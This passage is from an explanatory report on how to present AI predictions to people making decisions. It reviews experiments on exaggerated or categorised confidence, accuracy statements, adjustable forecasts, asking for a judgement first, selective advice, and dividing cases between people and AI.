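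Showing what the AI adds has the strongest theoretical case, because readers naturally treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, and this display makes that correct. The new evidence multiplies the odds by 9/14, moving them from 2 to 3 down to 3 to 7, so a reader who treats it as independent of their own reading gets exactly 30%. Separating out the new evidence also preserves more of it. The first AI in the planner's table averaged its one new piece with four old ones, so even a planner who allowed for the overlap could reduce the error only from 100 to 99. Seeing the new piece by itself would reduce it to 95.

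The designer can calculate the adjustment from past cases, the same way they calculate the AI's term in the regression for the weights. But an adjustment based on typical readers will be wrong for a reader who has noticed something unusual, so the display should show the finding as well as its strength. In the toxicity experiment by Guo and colleagues, each finding came with an excerpt from the conversation and a one-sentence explanation, so people could check it. However, that experiment tested findings that a displayed recommendation had missed, not findings that the participants had missed. A numerical adjustment like the one in the table remains untested.

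Naming the sources takes less work, since it needs no data on readers. It can stop a reader from treating the AI's 30% as independent confirmation, but the reader still won't know how much of that 30% is new. The students in Bonn could work out the missing estimates by subtraction, but nobody can do that with a scan. Designers should also keep the source line separate from any arguments for the AI's answer, given the results of the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues.

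The combined estimate spares readers the calculation, but they must enter their own probability first. It also gives them a new way to double-count evidence. A reader who treats the combined 30% as another opinion and combines it with their own 40% ends up back at 72%. The wording must therefore make clear that the figure replaces the reader's estimate, and a pilot should check whether people who see it still move above both numbers. The students who avoided the error in Bonn had complete instructions about where the combined figure came from.

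Withholding the prediction is the last resort, and Kong and colleagues recommend it when the AI is weak and the overlap is high. They recommend showing the AI's signal when the AI is of intermediate strength, and letting the AI decide alone once it is strong enough. Applying this rule requires a reasonably precise estimate of the overlap, and the harm from a mistake depends on the AI's strength. Hiding the prediction loses an improvement of at most 1% with the first system in the planner's table, but 7% with the second, even for a planner who neglects the overlap completely.

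## Choosing how and when the AI's prediction appears

A designer who decides to show the AI's prediction must also choose its form and timing. An estimate of 80% can appear as a percentage, as "above the approval threshold" or as a starting value that the user can change. It can appear before or after the user looks at the case, or only for some cases.

### Showing more confidence than the AI has

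If people give an AI's evidence too little weight, a designer could in principle exaggerate it. Suppose the prior is even, the user has no evidence of their own, and the AI's probability is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A user who gives the AI half weight takes the square root of the odds and ends at 2 to 1, or 67%. To bring this user to 80%, the display would have to show odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. In general:

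*log-odds of the evidence to display = log-odds of the AI's evidence / b*

At the radiologists' estimated weight of 0.26, the display would have to show 80% as 99.5%. The distortion can look even stranger when the condition is rare. In the earlier example of a condition that affects one patient in ten, an AI output of 50% was evidence of 9 to 1 in favour. For a user who gives that evidence half weight, the display would have to present evidence of 81 to 1 by showing the 50% as 90%.

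Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a version of this idea. They first collected almost 8,000 responses to yes-or-no questions about paintings, photographs of cities, sarcastic comments and people's incomes. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice marked on the same slider, and could then adjust their response. The advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, which stood in for an AI model and was roughly calibrated. Participants changed their response only about half the time.

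The researchers used these data to train a model that predicts whether someone will respond to a piece of advice and by how much. They then used the model to look for the change in displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers without reversing the recommendation. Their formula multiplies the log-odds of the advice by one number and adds another. The added number matters most for weak advice. If it is 1, for example, the display shows at least 73% confidence, even for advice barely better than a coin toss. The best formula they found included a large added number.

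In the main test, 200 people in the United States saw either the original or the altered confidence. The altered version increased people's accuracy and their confidence in the correct answer in nearly all four tasks. In a follow-up with 100 people in the United Kingdom, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The accuracy gain across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009). The gain was larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was right about 90% of the time, than for sarcasm and incomes, where it was right 78% of the time. This makes sense, because exaggerating the confidence makes people follow the advice more often, whether or not it is right.

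The obvious objection is that the display misinforms people. A doctor who gives the AI full weight would take the 94% literally, and might skip a confirmatory test they would have ordered at 80%. Users differ in how much weight they give the AI, so no single exaggeration suits them all. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their display can mislead users, and say the method is not suitable for practical use.

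The correction could also wear off. A user who learns the outcomes would notice that predictions shown as 94% come true only 80% of the time, and would start to discount them. The experiment could not detect this, because people took part only once and received no feedback on individual answers.

### Fewer, truthful categories

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose a way to influence people's decisions without showing them false numbers. The designer replaces the AI's predicted probability with a few categories, such as "above 50%" and "below 50%", and tells users where the cut-offs are. Each message is true but contains less information than the probability.

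Less information can lead to better decisions because a category groups cases in which people underreact with cases in which the AI is more certain. Suppose half of all loan applicants repay, a wrong approval is as costly as a wrong refusal, and 85% of the applicants whom the AI puts above 50% repay. A loan specialist has independent evidence against an applicant and gives the AI half weight:

| Specialist's own evidence | AI's probability of repayment | Bayesian benchmark | Specialist who sees the probability | Specialist who sees "above 50%" |
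|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 against | 75% | 60%, approve | 46%, refuse | 54%, approve |
| 2 to 1 against | 55% | 38%, refuse | 36%, refuse | 54%, approve |
| 3 to 1 against | 95% | 86%, approve | 59%, approve | 44%, refuse |

The category corrects the decision in the first row but causes mistakes in the other two, because the specialist can no longer distinguish 55% from 95%. Whether it helps overall depends on how common each kind of case is.

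Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if a person misweights the AI's probability, a designer who knew that person's own evidence in a case could always find a cut-off that led to better decisions than showing the probability. The designer rarely knows this evidence, so Dreyfuss and Hoong recommend putting the cut-off at the point where someone who had only the AI's output would change their decision. This is 50% when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 20% for a doctor who considers a miss four times as bad. The recommendation is an approximation that works best if small changes in the cut-off hardly affect who follows the message, and if the people who follow it have similar evidence, on average, to everyone else.

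In a test of the method, 149 loan specialists in the United States, with an average of 12 years' experience, completed ten practice cases and then decided on 50 real past applications each, ten in each of five conditions. They earned 10 cents for every correct decision. Actual repayments determined whether the AI had been right, so the correct answers were not in dispute.

| What the specialists saw with the application | Correct decisions |
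|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's probability | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% cut-off, which the theory recommended, did significantly better than every other condition. The other cut-offs did no better than showing the probability, so the benefit came from choosing the right cut-off and not just from simplicity. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the 50% cut-off than with the probability, taking around 43 seconds per application.

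When the specialists could choose their display, 69 chose the probability, 45 a two-category message and 35 no AI. Those who chose the two-category message were willing to give up an average of 3.8 cents of their 10-cent bonus to have it. Many also wanted a cut-off above 50%, which would probably have made their decisions worse, so a designer should not leave the cut-off entirely to users.

The experiment suited this kind of display unusually well, because the specialists' own assessments added nothing to the AI's. The benchmark was to follow the AI, which would have been right 82% of the time, so the mistake in the second row of the example could not occur. The specialists still overruled the message often enough to fall eight points short of that benchmark. Where people have valuable private information, they need to know how strong the AI's evidence is to weigh it against their own, and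 a category doesn't show that.

Dreyfuss and Hoong also report a conflicting result from a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and others, in which participants did no better with categories than with the full probability. Those participants came from an online panel, and their display showed the average AI score within each category, so several differences could explain the conflict.

Showing the prediction as one of three categories could be a reasonable compromise. Mortgage lenders in the United States already use automated systems that give results such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". The radiologists did worse when they saw mid-range probabilities, so their display could replace those numbers with a middle category that means the case needs a full reading. Nobody seems to have tested this in radiology.

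### Stating how accurate the AI is

Stating the AI's accuracy is an honest way to change how much weight people give its predictions. This made almost no difference in the age-guessing experiment, but Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* that stating accuracy increased people's use of advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. People also used the more accurate sources more.

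In the same experiment, participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. A stated figure influenced them more than this general expectation did, so it may be unwise to rely on a system's reputation.

Greater use of advice improves decisions only if people were using it too little. Stating the AI's accuracy takes little effort and is worth doing for honesty's sake, but a designer should not count on it to correct people's tendency to give the AI's advice too little weight. The figure should come from cases like those the user will see, since 90% accuracy on easy cases is little evidence of how the AI will do on hard ones.

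### Letting people adjust the forecast

People who have seen an algorithm err may stop using it, and then changing how its predictions appear can't help them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* tested whether people would keep using an algorithm's forecasts if they had some control over them. In its first experiment, 288 participants predicted 20 school students' results on a mathematics test. They learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, while others could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or change 10 of the 20 by any amount.

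Participants were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could modify its forecasts, and their predictions were more accurate as a result. In a second experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered, which suggests that people wanted some control but not necessarily much. In a third experiment, people who could make adjustments were more satisfied with the process and more willing to use an algorithm again.

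Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a different task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. They knew that the model used the same information and had an average error of 80 bicycles. Half also saw graphs of how each variable affected the model's forecast.

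| Control over the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model | Average error, in bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 128 |
| Adjustments of up to 50 bicycles | 74% | 110 |
| Any adjustment, with the forecast always visible | No choice offered | 100 |

Seeing graphs of how the model worked made little difference. Of the participants who had a choice, 64% of those who saw the graphs chose the model, compared with 60% of those who did not. Those who saw the graphs also had a slightly lower average error (109 against 116). Neither difference was statistically significant, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed more than 1,000 participants to detect such small effects reliably.

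Letting people adjust the model's forecasts helped because more people used the model, even though the adjustments themselves increased the error. In the group that could not adjust the forecasts, participants who chose the model should have had an error of about 80 bicycles, which means that the rest averaged about 180. Not using the model therefore added about 100 bicycles of error per forecast. People who could adjust the forecasts freely had an average error of 100, only about 20 more than if they had copied the model.

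This remedy is therefore useful where people can ignore the system, and much less useful where they already see every forecast and can change it. Any limit on adjustments also has to leave room for what people know and the system doesn't. If a manager knows that a promotion will add 40 units to sales but can change the forecast by only 10, the forecast will leave out most of the promotion's effect.

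### Marking doubtful statements in an AI's text

A language model's answer usually comes without a probability, and it can contain a single wrong statement among many correct ones. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti and colleagues found that people who researched a purchase with a language model decided about as accurately as people who used an ordinary search engine, as long as the model's information was reliable. When the information was wrong, they relied on the model too much.

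In a second experiment, the researchers used the model's confidence to highlight in colour statements that might be incorrect. This helped people spot wrong information substantially more often and make more accurate decisions. Most other measures did not change, so the highlighting seems to have had no obvious downside.

*HoT* (2025) instead highlighted the facts that a language model had used to answer arithmetic and reading questions. People had up to two minutes to check the model's answers. With the highlights, they decided about 15 seconds faster but were more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Highlights on supporting facts therefore suit users who waste time checking correct answers. A designer whose users accept too many errors should mark the doubtful parts instead.

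Marks for doubt are only as reliable as the model's estimate of its own confidence. If the model is confident in a wrong statement, the statement goes unmarked, and readers may take the lack of colour to mean that someone has checked it. Designers can test for this in the same way as for unmarked findings on medical images, using confident errors as the unmarked cases.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the AI's

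The timing of a prediction can matter as much as how it is presented, because someone who sees the AI's answer first may never make their own judgement. Designers usually address this by asking people to record their judgement before they see the AI's. They can also delay the AI's answer or show it only on request.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared these three designs in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people. Overall, people relied less on wrong AI advice with these designs than when they saw a recommendation and an explanation straight away. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. When advice appears only on request, many people also never ask for it, as the forecasting experiment with typed codes showed.

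Asking people to make their own prediction before they see the AI's only partly protects their judgement. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would break the conditions of their release. The most accurate group made their own predictions before seeing an algorithm's. Their first prediction was better than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, but in about a third of those cases they made it worse after seeing the algorithm's.

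Dreyfuss and Hoong found no systematic effect of timing on decisions or final probabilities in the loan experiment. They varied whether specialists saw the application or the AI's output first, and whether specialists gave a probability before seeing both. But they used each of the less common versions in only a tenth of cases, so they could have missed a small effect.

A designer can also require people to find their own evidence before they accept an AI's alert, instead of asking only for their opinion. Lee (2026), in *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, describes a test of this at Duolingo, whose online English exam uses AI to detect cheating. The researchers added false alerts to recordings of honest test takers and gave the recordings to experienced reviewers as ordinary work. The reviewers rejected only 50% of the false alerts.

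The researchers then changed the guidelines so that alerts counted as preliminary and reviewers had to find independent evidence of cheating in the video before upholding them. The share of false alerts that reviewers rejected rose to 71%, but the share of genuine alerts they rejected also rose, from 9% to 13%. The researchers compared successive studies rather than randomly assigned groups, so the new guidelines may not explain all of the change.

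Whether such a rule reduces mistakes depends on how many alerts are genuine. If 50 of every 100 alerts are genuine, the rule prevents about ten false accusations and misses two more cheats. If 90 are genuine, it prevents about two false accusations and misses nearly four more cheats. The rule prevents as many mistakes as it causes when 84% of alerts are genuine. An organisation that considers a false accusation much worse than a missed cheat should keep the rule even when the share is well above 84%.

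**The risk of anchoring.** Someone who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up, even for good advice. Participants in the age-guessing experiment seldom changed their first answers, but they all had to give one, so the experiment cannot show how much of their reluctance came from having recorded an answer.

The cost of anchoring depends on the quality of the AI. Suppose that recording a first judgement lowers the weight people give an AI's forecast from 0.6 to 0.4. Using the earlier formula for independent errors, people would obtain these shares of the possible reduction in squared error:

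| Best weight on the AI | Without a first judgement (weight 0.6) | With a first judgement (weight 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 75% |

Having people judge a case before they see the AI's prediction is very valuable when the AI is weaker than the person and harmful when the AI is much stronger. People who have to answer first may also examine the case more carefully and so have better evidence of their own, a benefit the table leaves out. This matters most in monitoring tasks, where people otherwise miss whatever the AI fails to flag.

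### Advising only when it is likely to help

Once a person has made a first judgement, the system can also compare it with the AI's prediction and decide whether showing the prediction would help. Noti and Chen trained a model to make this choice, using 6,250 predictions that people had made about defendants without help. The model learned to identify when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person's first judgement.

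They tested it with 1,096 online participants, who each predicted the risk for 50 defendants. Everyone answered first and could revise if they then saw the algorithm's prediction. The score is 1 minus the squared error, and the algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The last column gives the average weight on advice when the prediction appeared.

| When participants saw the algorithm's prediction | Score | Weight on advice |
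|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| At random, in about a third of cases | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| When the trained model expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Exactly when the algorithm was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 0.79 |

Choosing when to advise did significantly better than always advising, even though participants saw the prediction in only 37% of cases. The last row is an upper limit, since no real system has access to the outcome in advance. The trained model made the right choice in 74% of cases, so a more accurate one could improve results further.

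People responded much more strongly to advice when they saw it less often, which Noti and Chen call the *scarcity effect*. It also appeared within the group that received advice at random, where participants who happened to see fewer predictions gave each one more weight. But the experiment was not designed to isolate the cause, and the effect could fade over months of use.

Constant advice also changed people's first answers. Participants who never saw the algorithm gave a risk of zero in 10.5% of their predictions, and these were more accurate than their other predictions. The algorithm never predicted zero. People who saw all of its predictions almost stopped predicting zero, while people who received selected advice continued to do so. A recorded first judgement may therefore become less independent the longer someone works with an AI.

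Someone who answered 30% for every defendant would have scored about 0.78, as much as the participants with selective advice, because about 33% of the defendants broke the conditions of their release. Part of the gain from selective advice could come from moving people away from extreme answers, which a reminder of the base rate might also do.

Selective advice also changed the kind of mistakes people made. If any prediction above 30% counts as high risk, participants with selective advice wrongly classed 23% of harmless defendants as high risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they also wrongly classed 51% of defendants who broke the conditions as low risk, compared with 42% under constant advice. A court might not want this trade-off, even with a better average score, so the designer should train the model to account for how harmful each kind of mistake is, as well as for accuracy.

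### Matching the display to the error

Once the designer has measured the error, this table gives the display change that addresses it.

| Measured error | Display change | Evidence so far | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People give the AI too little weight, even after recalibration, and know little that it does not | A few truthful categories, with a cut-off where the decision should change | Four points more accurate than the probability among loan specialists; no gain in a fact-checking experiment | Hides the strength of the AI's evidence |
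| People stop using the AI after seeing it err | Forecasts that users can adjust | Share choosing the model rose from 51% to 74% | Adjustments without new information tend to add error |
| The weight on the AI does not depend on its reliability | A statement of its accuracy, if possible for similar cases | Mixed: more use of advice in one experiment, almost no effect in two others | A misleading figure for unusual cases |
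| People neglect base rates | Counts of people in place of percentages | Correct answers rose from 16% to 46% | More than half of the answers were still wrong |
| People neglect their own evidence once the AI has given an answer | A first judgement, or independent evidence before accepting an alert | Rejections of false alerts rose from 50% to 71% | More rejections of correct advice |
| People give the AI the same weight whether or not they have private information | A list of what the AI leaves out, or a question about the adjustment only | Prediction error fell by 25% and 34% in separate experiments | Unnecessary adjustments |
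| People count shared evidence twice | Only what the AI adds to the person's own reading | Theory and tests of related displays | Wrong for readers who differ from the typical one |
| People overlook a feature that would change their decision | A mark on that feature | Error fell by about one extra point with a complementary AI | Harm if the AI adds little; more misses of unmarked findings |
| People accept false statements in an AI's text | Colours on doubtful statements | People spotted more errors and decided better | Confident errors have no mark |
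| The AI helps in some recognisable cases and does harm in others | Advice only where it is likely to help | Score of 0.781, compared with 0.770 for constant advice | A different balance between false alarms and misses |

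## Testing the display against simpler alternatives

Most of the display changes in this table are supported by one or two experiments, and several could do harm under other conditions. A designer therefore has to test a new display on the task it is meant for. Comparing people who use the display only with people who have no AI is too easy a test, because showing the AI's prediction alone might help just as much, and the AI might do even better if nobody could overrule it.

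### Six conditions

A fair test of a display that highlights evidence has six conditions:

| Condition | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| Person alone | Whether the AI helps people at all |
| AI alone | Whether people improve on the AI's answers or make them worse |
| Person with the plain AI prediction | Whether the new display adds anything to the prediction |
| Person with the new display | The result to compare with all the others |
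| Person with the same number of highlights, placed at random | Whether it matters which features the display highlights |
| A rule that gives some cases to the AI and the rest to people | Whether people and the AI need to work on the same cases |

The random highlights work like a placebo. Any highlight can make people slow down and look at a case again, so beating the plain prediction does not prove that the designer chose the right features. The random highlights should match the real ones in number, size and colour. Random highlights may also mislead people, so a display that beats only them could still be worse than one with no highlights. The house-price experiment did not test random highlights. Its highlights could have worked just by making people look harder, although that would not explain why they seemed to do harm with the less complementary AI.

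Only four of the conditions need participants from the start. The designer can score the AI alone by running it on the test cases, and can estimate the dividing rule's score by combining the AI's answers on the cases the rule would leave to it with people's unaided answers on the rest. The designer should choose the rule's cut-off using other cases, because a cut-off chosen to fit the test cases will look better than it is. If the rule does about as well as the new display, the designer should add a condition that tests it with its own participants, since people may judge cases differently when they receive only those that are hard for the AI.

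Small differences take a lot of data to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a common approximation is:

*judgements per condition = 16 × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / difference²*

If people are right about 75% of the time, detecting a difference of four percentage points takes about 1,900 judgements per condition, and detecting a difference of two points takes about 7,500. The number needed is usually higher, because judgements by the same person or about the same case tend to be alike. Asking each participant to use every display, in random order, reduces the number of people needed, but habits from one display can carry over to the next. The analyst can check for this by repeating the comparison using only the judgements each person made with their first display.

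### Why more agreement is not success

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions. With a plain prediction, people follow it in 60 of those 80 cases and in 8 of the 20 where it is wrong. Overruling a wrong answer produces the right one, so people make 60 + 12 = 72 correct decisions. The designer then tries a new display:

| | Plain prediction | New display | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
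| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 60 | 66 | 80 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 8 | 18 | 20 |
| Agreement with the AI | 68 | 84 | 100 |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 68 | 80 |

Agreement with the AI rises from 68 to 84 cases, and a designer who measured only trust or reliance would report this as a success. But 10 of the 16 extra agreements are with wrong answers, so people make four more mistakes than before. The AI alone would have made 80 correct decisions, more than people made with either display. If people get 65 right without any AI, a designer who compared the new display only with that baseline would also report an improvement.

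The new display led people to follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. They followed 82.5% of its right answers, up from 75% with the plain prediction, and 90% of its wrong answers, up from 40%. Which display is better therefore depends on the AI's accuracy. If these shares stayed the same with an AI that was right in 95 cases out of 100, people would make about 79 correct decisions with the new display and 74 with the plain prediction. Under the same assumption, the new display is better once the AI is right more than about 87% of the time.

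Designers often add extra AI errors to a test to get enough of them to measure how people respond. They should then calculate the share of correct decisions separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, and combine the two shares using the AI's error rate in real use. Otherwise the test will make a display that encourages agreement look worse than it would be in practice.

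The designer should also score decisions by their consequences, using the same weights for misses and false alarms that set the threshold for action. A display that prevents six false alarms but causes four misses does more harm than good if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

The weights *b* and *d* help explain why decision quality changes. The designer can use the same unaided judgements to estimate both weights for the plain prediction and for the new display, then check whether the new display moved them closer to the benchmark. If *b* rises and decisions get worse, people may be counting shared evidence twice or following the AI where their own information is better. The designer should also compare how often people detect unmarked findings with each display, and how long they take per case.

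### How often people and AI together beat the better of the two

Past experiments suggest that the AI alone will be the hardest condition to beat. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

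People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

| Results included | Combination compared with the better of the two (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
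| People better than the AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

In decision tasks people chose between fixed options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks was not, and it was estimated from only 34 results. Most decision-support displays are for decision tasks, where the average effect was a loss.

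One of the experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They were 81% accurate at classifying bird photographs on their own and 90% accurate with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits both results, but the experiment did not test it.

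On average across these experiments, showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. That is a reason for modest expectations, but it is weak evidence about a display designed to correct a measured error. The average includes displays that researchers added without knowing which evidence people underweighted, and a display's benefit in one task can cancel out its harm in another.

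The same researchers have since automated the review so that it can include new studies as they appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Much as before, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure shrank to −0.20 when the researchers left out unusual experiments. AI alone outperformed people alone mainly in decision tasks, and the two performed about equally well in creation tasks.

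Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update could be compared with the AI alone, so the other 397 can show whether AI helped people but not whether people helped the AI. Results were better when people and the AI handled different parts of the work, compared with people alone (p = 0.005) and with whichever of the two did better alone (p = 0.031). Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in the earlier review. But Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

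AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. When a model from a different company rechecked samples of 30 papers, it agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers. The researchers also checked only small samples themselves. The overall pattern is more trustworthy than the result for any single subgroup, because it matches a review that people did of almost entirely different studies.

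### Letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about

The strongest alternative to a better display is a rule that divides the cases between people and the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested such a rule against several displays, and its August 2026 version reports the results. Participants in the United States judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true, as about 65% of them were. Participants could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not.

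The method starts from a single curve, which the researchers call *V*. It gives the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see each possible AI probability. Estimating it and finding the best policy takes four steps:

1. Adjust the AI's probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true.
2. Show people these probabilities and record how often they are right at each one.
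3. Compare their accuracy with what the AI would achieve alone. At a probability of 90% or 10%, for instance, the AI would be right 90% of the time.
4. Give the AI the cases where its accuracy is higher, and give people the rest.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI could only have guessed. But when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by copying it. The best rule therefore let the AI decide those statements and left the rest to people.

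The curve also shows that people doing this task should see exact probabilities rather than rounded or grouped ones. People were right about 73% of the time when they saw a probability of 24%, and 79% of the time when they saw 81%, an average of 76%. A single message covering equal numbers of both kinds of statement would have to give a probability of about 52%, and people were right only about 63% of the time when they saw that figure. *V* bends upwards across its whole range, so merging probabilities never helps in this task.

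These calculations assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, whatever the wording and whichever other cases they receive. The researchers tested this in a second stage, in which 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies:

| Policy | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| People decide, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide and see the exact probability | 72.3% |
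| People decide and see one of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything (calculated) | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

All five results were within 1.6 points of the predictions from the first stage. Dividing the cases between people and the AI did better than having either decide all of them. Once the cases were divided, showing people the AI's probability added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The test was large enough to detect a difference of 1.4 points, so a substantial benefit is unlikely. The radiology experiment's calculations on assigning cases were consistent with these results.

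A formula that combined people's own reported probabilities with the AI's was right 75.3% of the time, barely more than the best division of cases. So even a display that corrected every error in people's weights could have gained little over dividing the cases, unless people knew more than they reported.

The researchers also asked why people responded too little to the AI. Fitting the updating model gave weights of *b* = 0.8 on the AI's evidence and *d* = 1.6 on people's own. In the background example, these weights lead to a judgement of 50% instead of 25%. The larger error is in *d*. People saw the correct answer after every statement, yet 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true.

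In a more flexible model, correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting the neglect of the AI. A display that told these participants to trust the AI more would therefore have addressed the smaller problem. The radiologists had shown the opposite pattern. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves. The analysis was not preregistered, and it assumes that all participants combine evidence in the same way.

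The best display also depends on what the designer wants to maximise. If the aim had been agreement with the AI, the best display based on the same data would have been a message with only two categories, split at about 52%. That resembles the display that worked for the loan specialists, whose own assessments added nothing to the AI's. But the fact-checkers knew things that the AI did not, so choosing the display that maximised agreement would have made their judgements less accurate than the best display could.

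### When a person has to decide

Dividing cases is not always an option. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* points out that the EU's AI Act includes a duty of human oversight for high-risk applications. A rule that lets the AI decide high-confidence cases alone may not satisfy such a duty, so the designer should settle that legal question before testing the rule.

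The display matters much more when a person must make every decision. In the fact-checking experiment, showing the AI's probability raised people's accuracy by about 3.5 points when they decided every case. Combining the evidence correctly would have added at least another two points. The three-message version did as well as the exact probability, so the designer could choose whichever is easier to read.

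Another reason to involve a person is that they may know something the AI doesn't, and a rule based on the AI's confidence can miss this. A forecasting system with no data on promotions may be just as confident about a product that goes on promotion next week as about any other. The rule would then let the system decide the case where the manager's knowledge is most valuable. The designer can add a condition that sends every product on the promotions calendar to the manager, and test the revised rule.

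The fact-checking experiment also tested only messages that gave a probability, so the results don't show what would happen if a display highlighted evidence, explained the AI's answer or trained people to judge their own accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues name training and richer communication between people and AI as open questions. These could add information or correct people's overconfidence, which changing the form of a probability did not do.

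An experiment at Google DeepMind gives the best evidence that the right display can work better than dividing the cases between people and AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by the chatbot Gemini. An AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those judgements that matched the most common one.

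| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, people alone otherwise | 89.3% |
| AI when confident, people with the AI's evidence otherwise | 91.3% |

People judged the 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. Without help, they were right about 71.3% of these, and the AI was right about 60.5%. In the last row, people saw the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. For the total accuracy to reach 91.3%, they must have been right about 85% of the time. Displays that also showed the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict led people to rely on the AI too much.

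The AI's evidence was therefore useful in the cases where its conclusions were poor. This fits the experiment on toxic conversations, in which people gained more from findings they could interpret than from a prediction. It may also explain why the AI's probability added so little to the division of cases in the fact-checking experiment. People learn almost nothing from a probability near 50%, but a web page that the AI found while estimating it may settle the question.

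The gain from dividing the cases is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off after it gave some of the highest accuracy on these same sentences. Majority voting also required several people to check each sentence, which many workplaces could not afford. A designer should compare the cost of the extra judgements with the value of preventing more mistakes.

### Repeating the test

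A test with new users may overstate how much a display helps experienced ones. As the fact-checkers at Google DeepMind gained practice, the display with evidence stopped helping, and the displays that pushed people towards an answer became harmful. A designer should therefore repeat the test after people have used the display for some time.

Exaggerated probabilities could also stop working as people learn to discount them. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that accuracy would be 74.7% as long as people took the exaggerated figures at face value, compared with 73.5% for honest figures. Once people learned what the exaggerated figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, because the exaggeration had removed information they could have used. These are predictions from the curve, not experimental results, but a one-hour test would show only the initial gain.

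Changes to the AI are a more frequent reason to test again. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into a single index of how capable language models are. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven weeks* reports that the lead on this index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and Epoch AI's analysis, published on 2 July 2026, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The radiologists who read every patient in all four conditions needed at least six weeks to finish. A new model could take the lead before a test of that length produced results.

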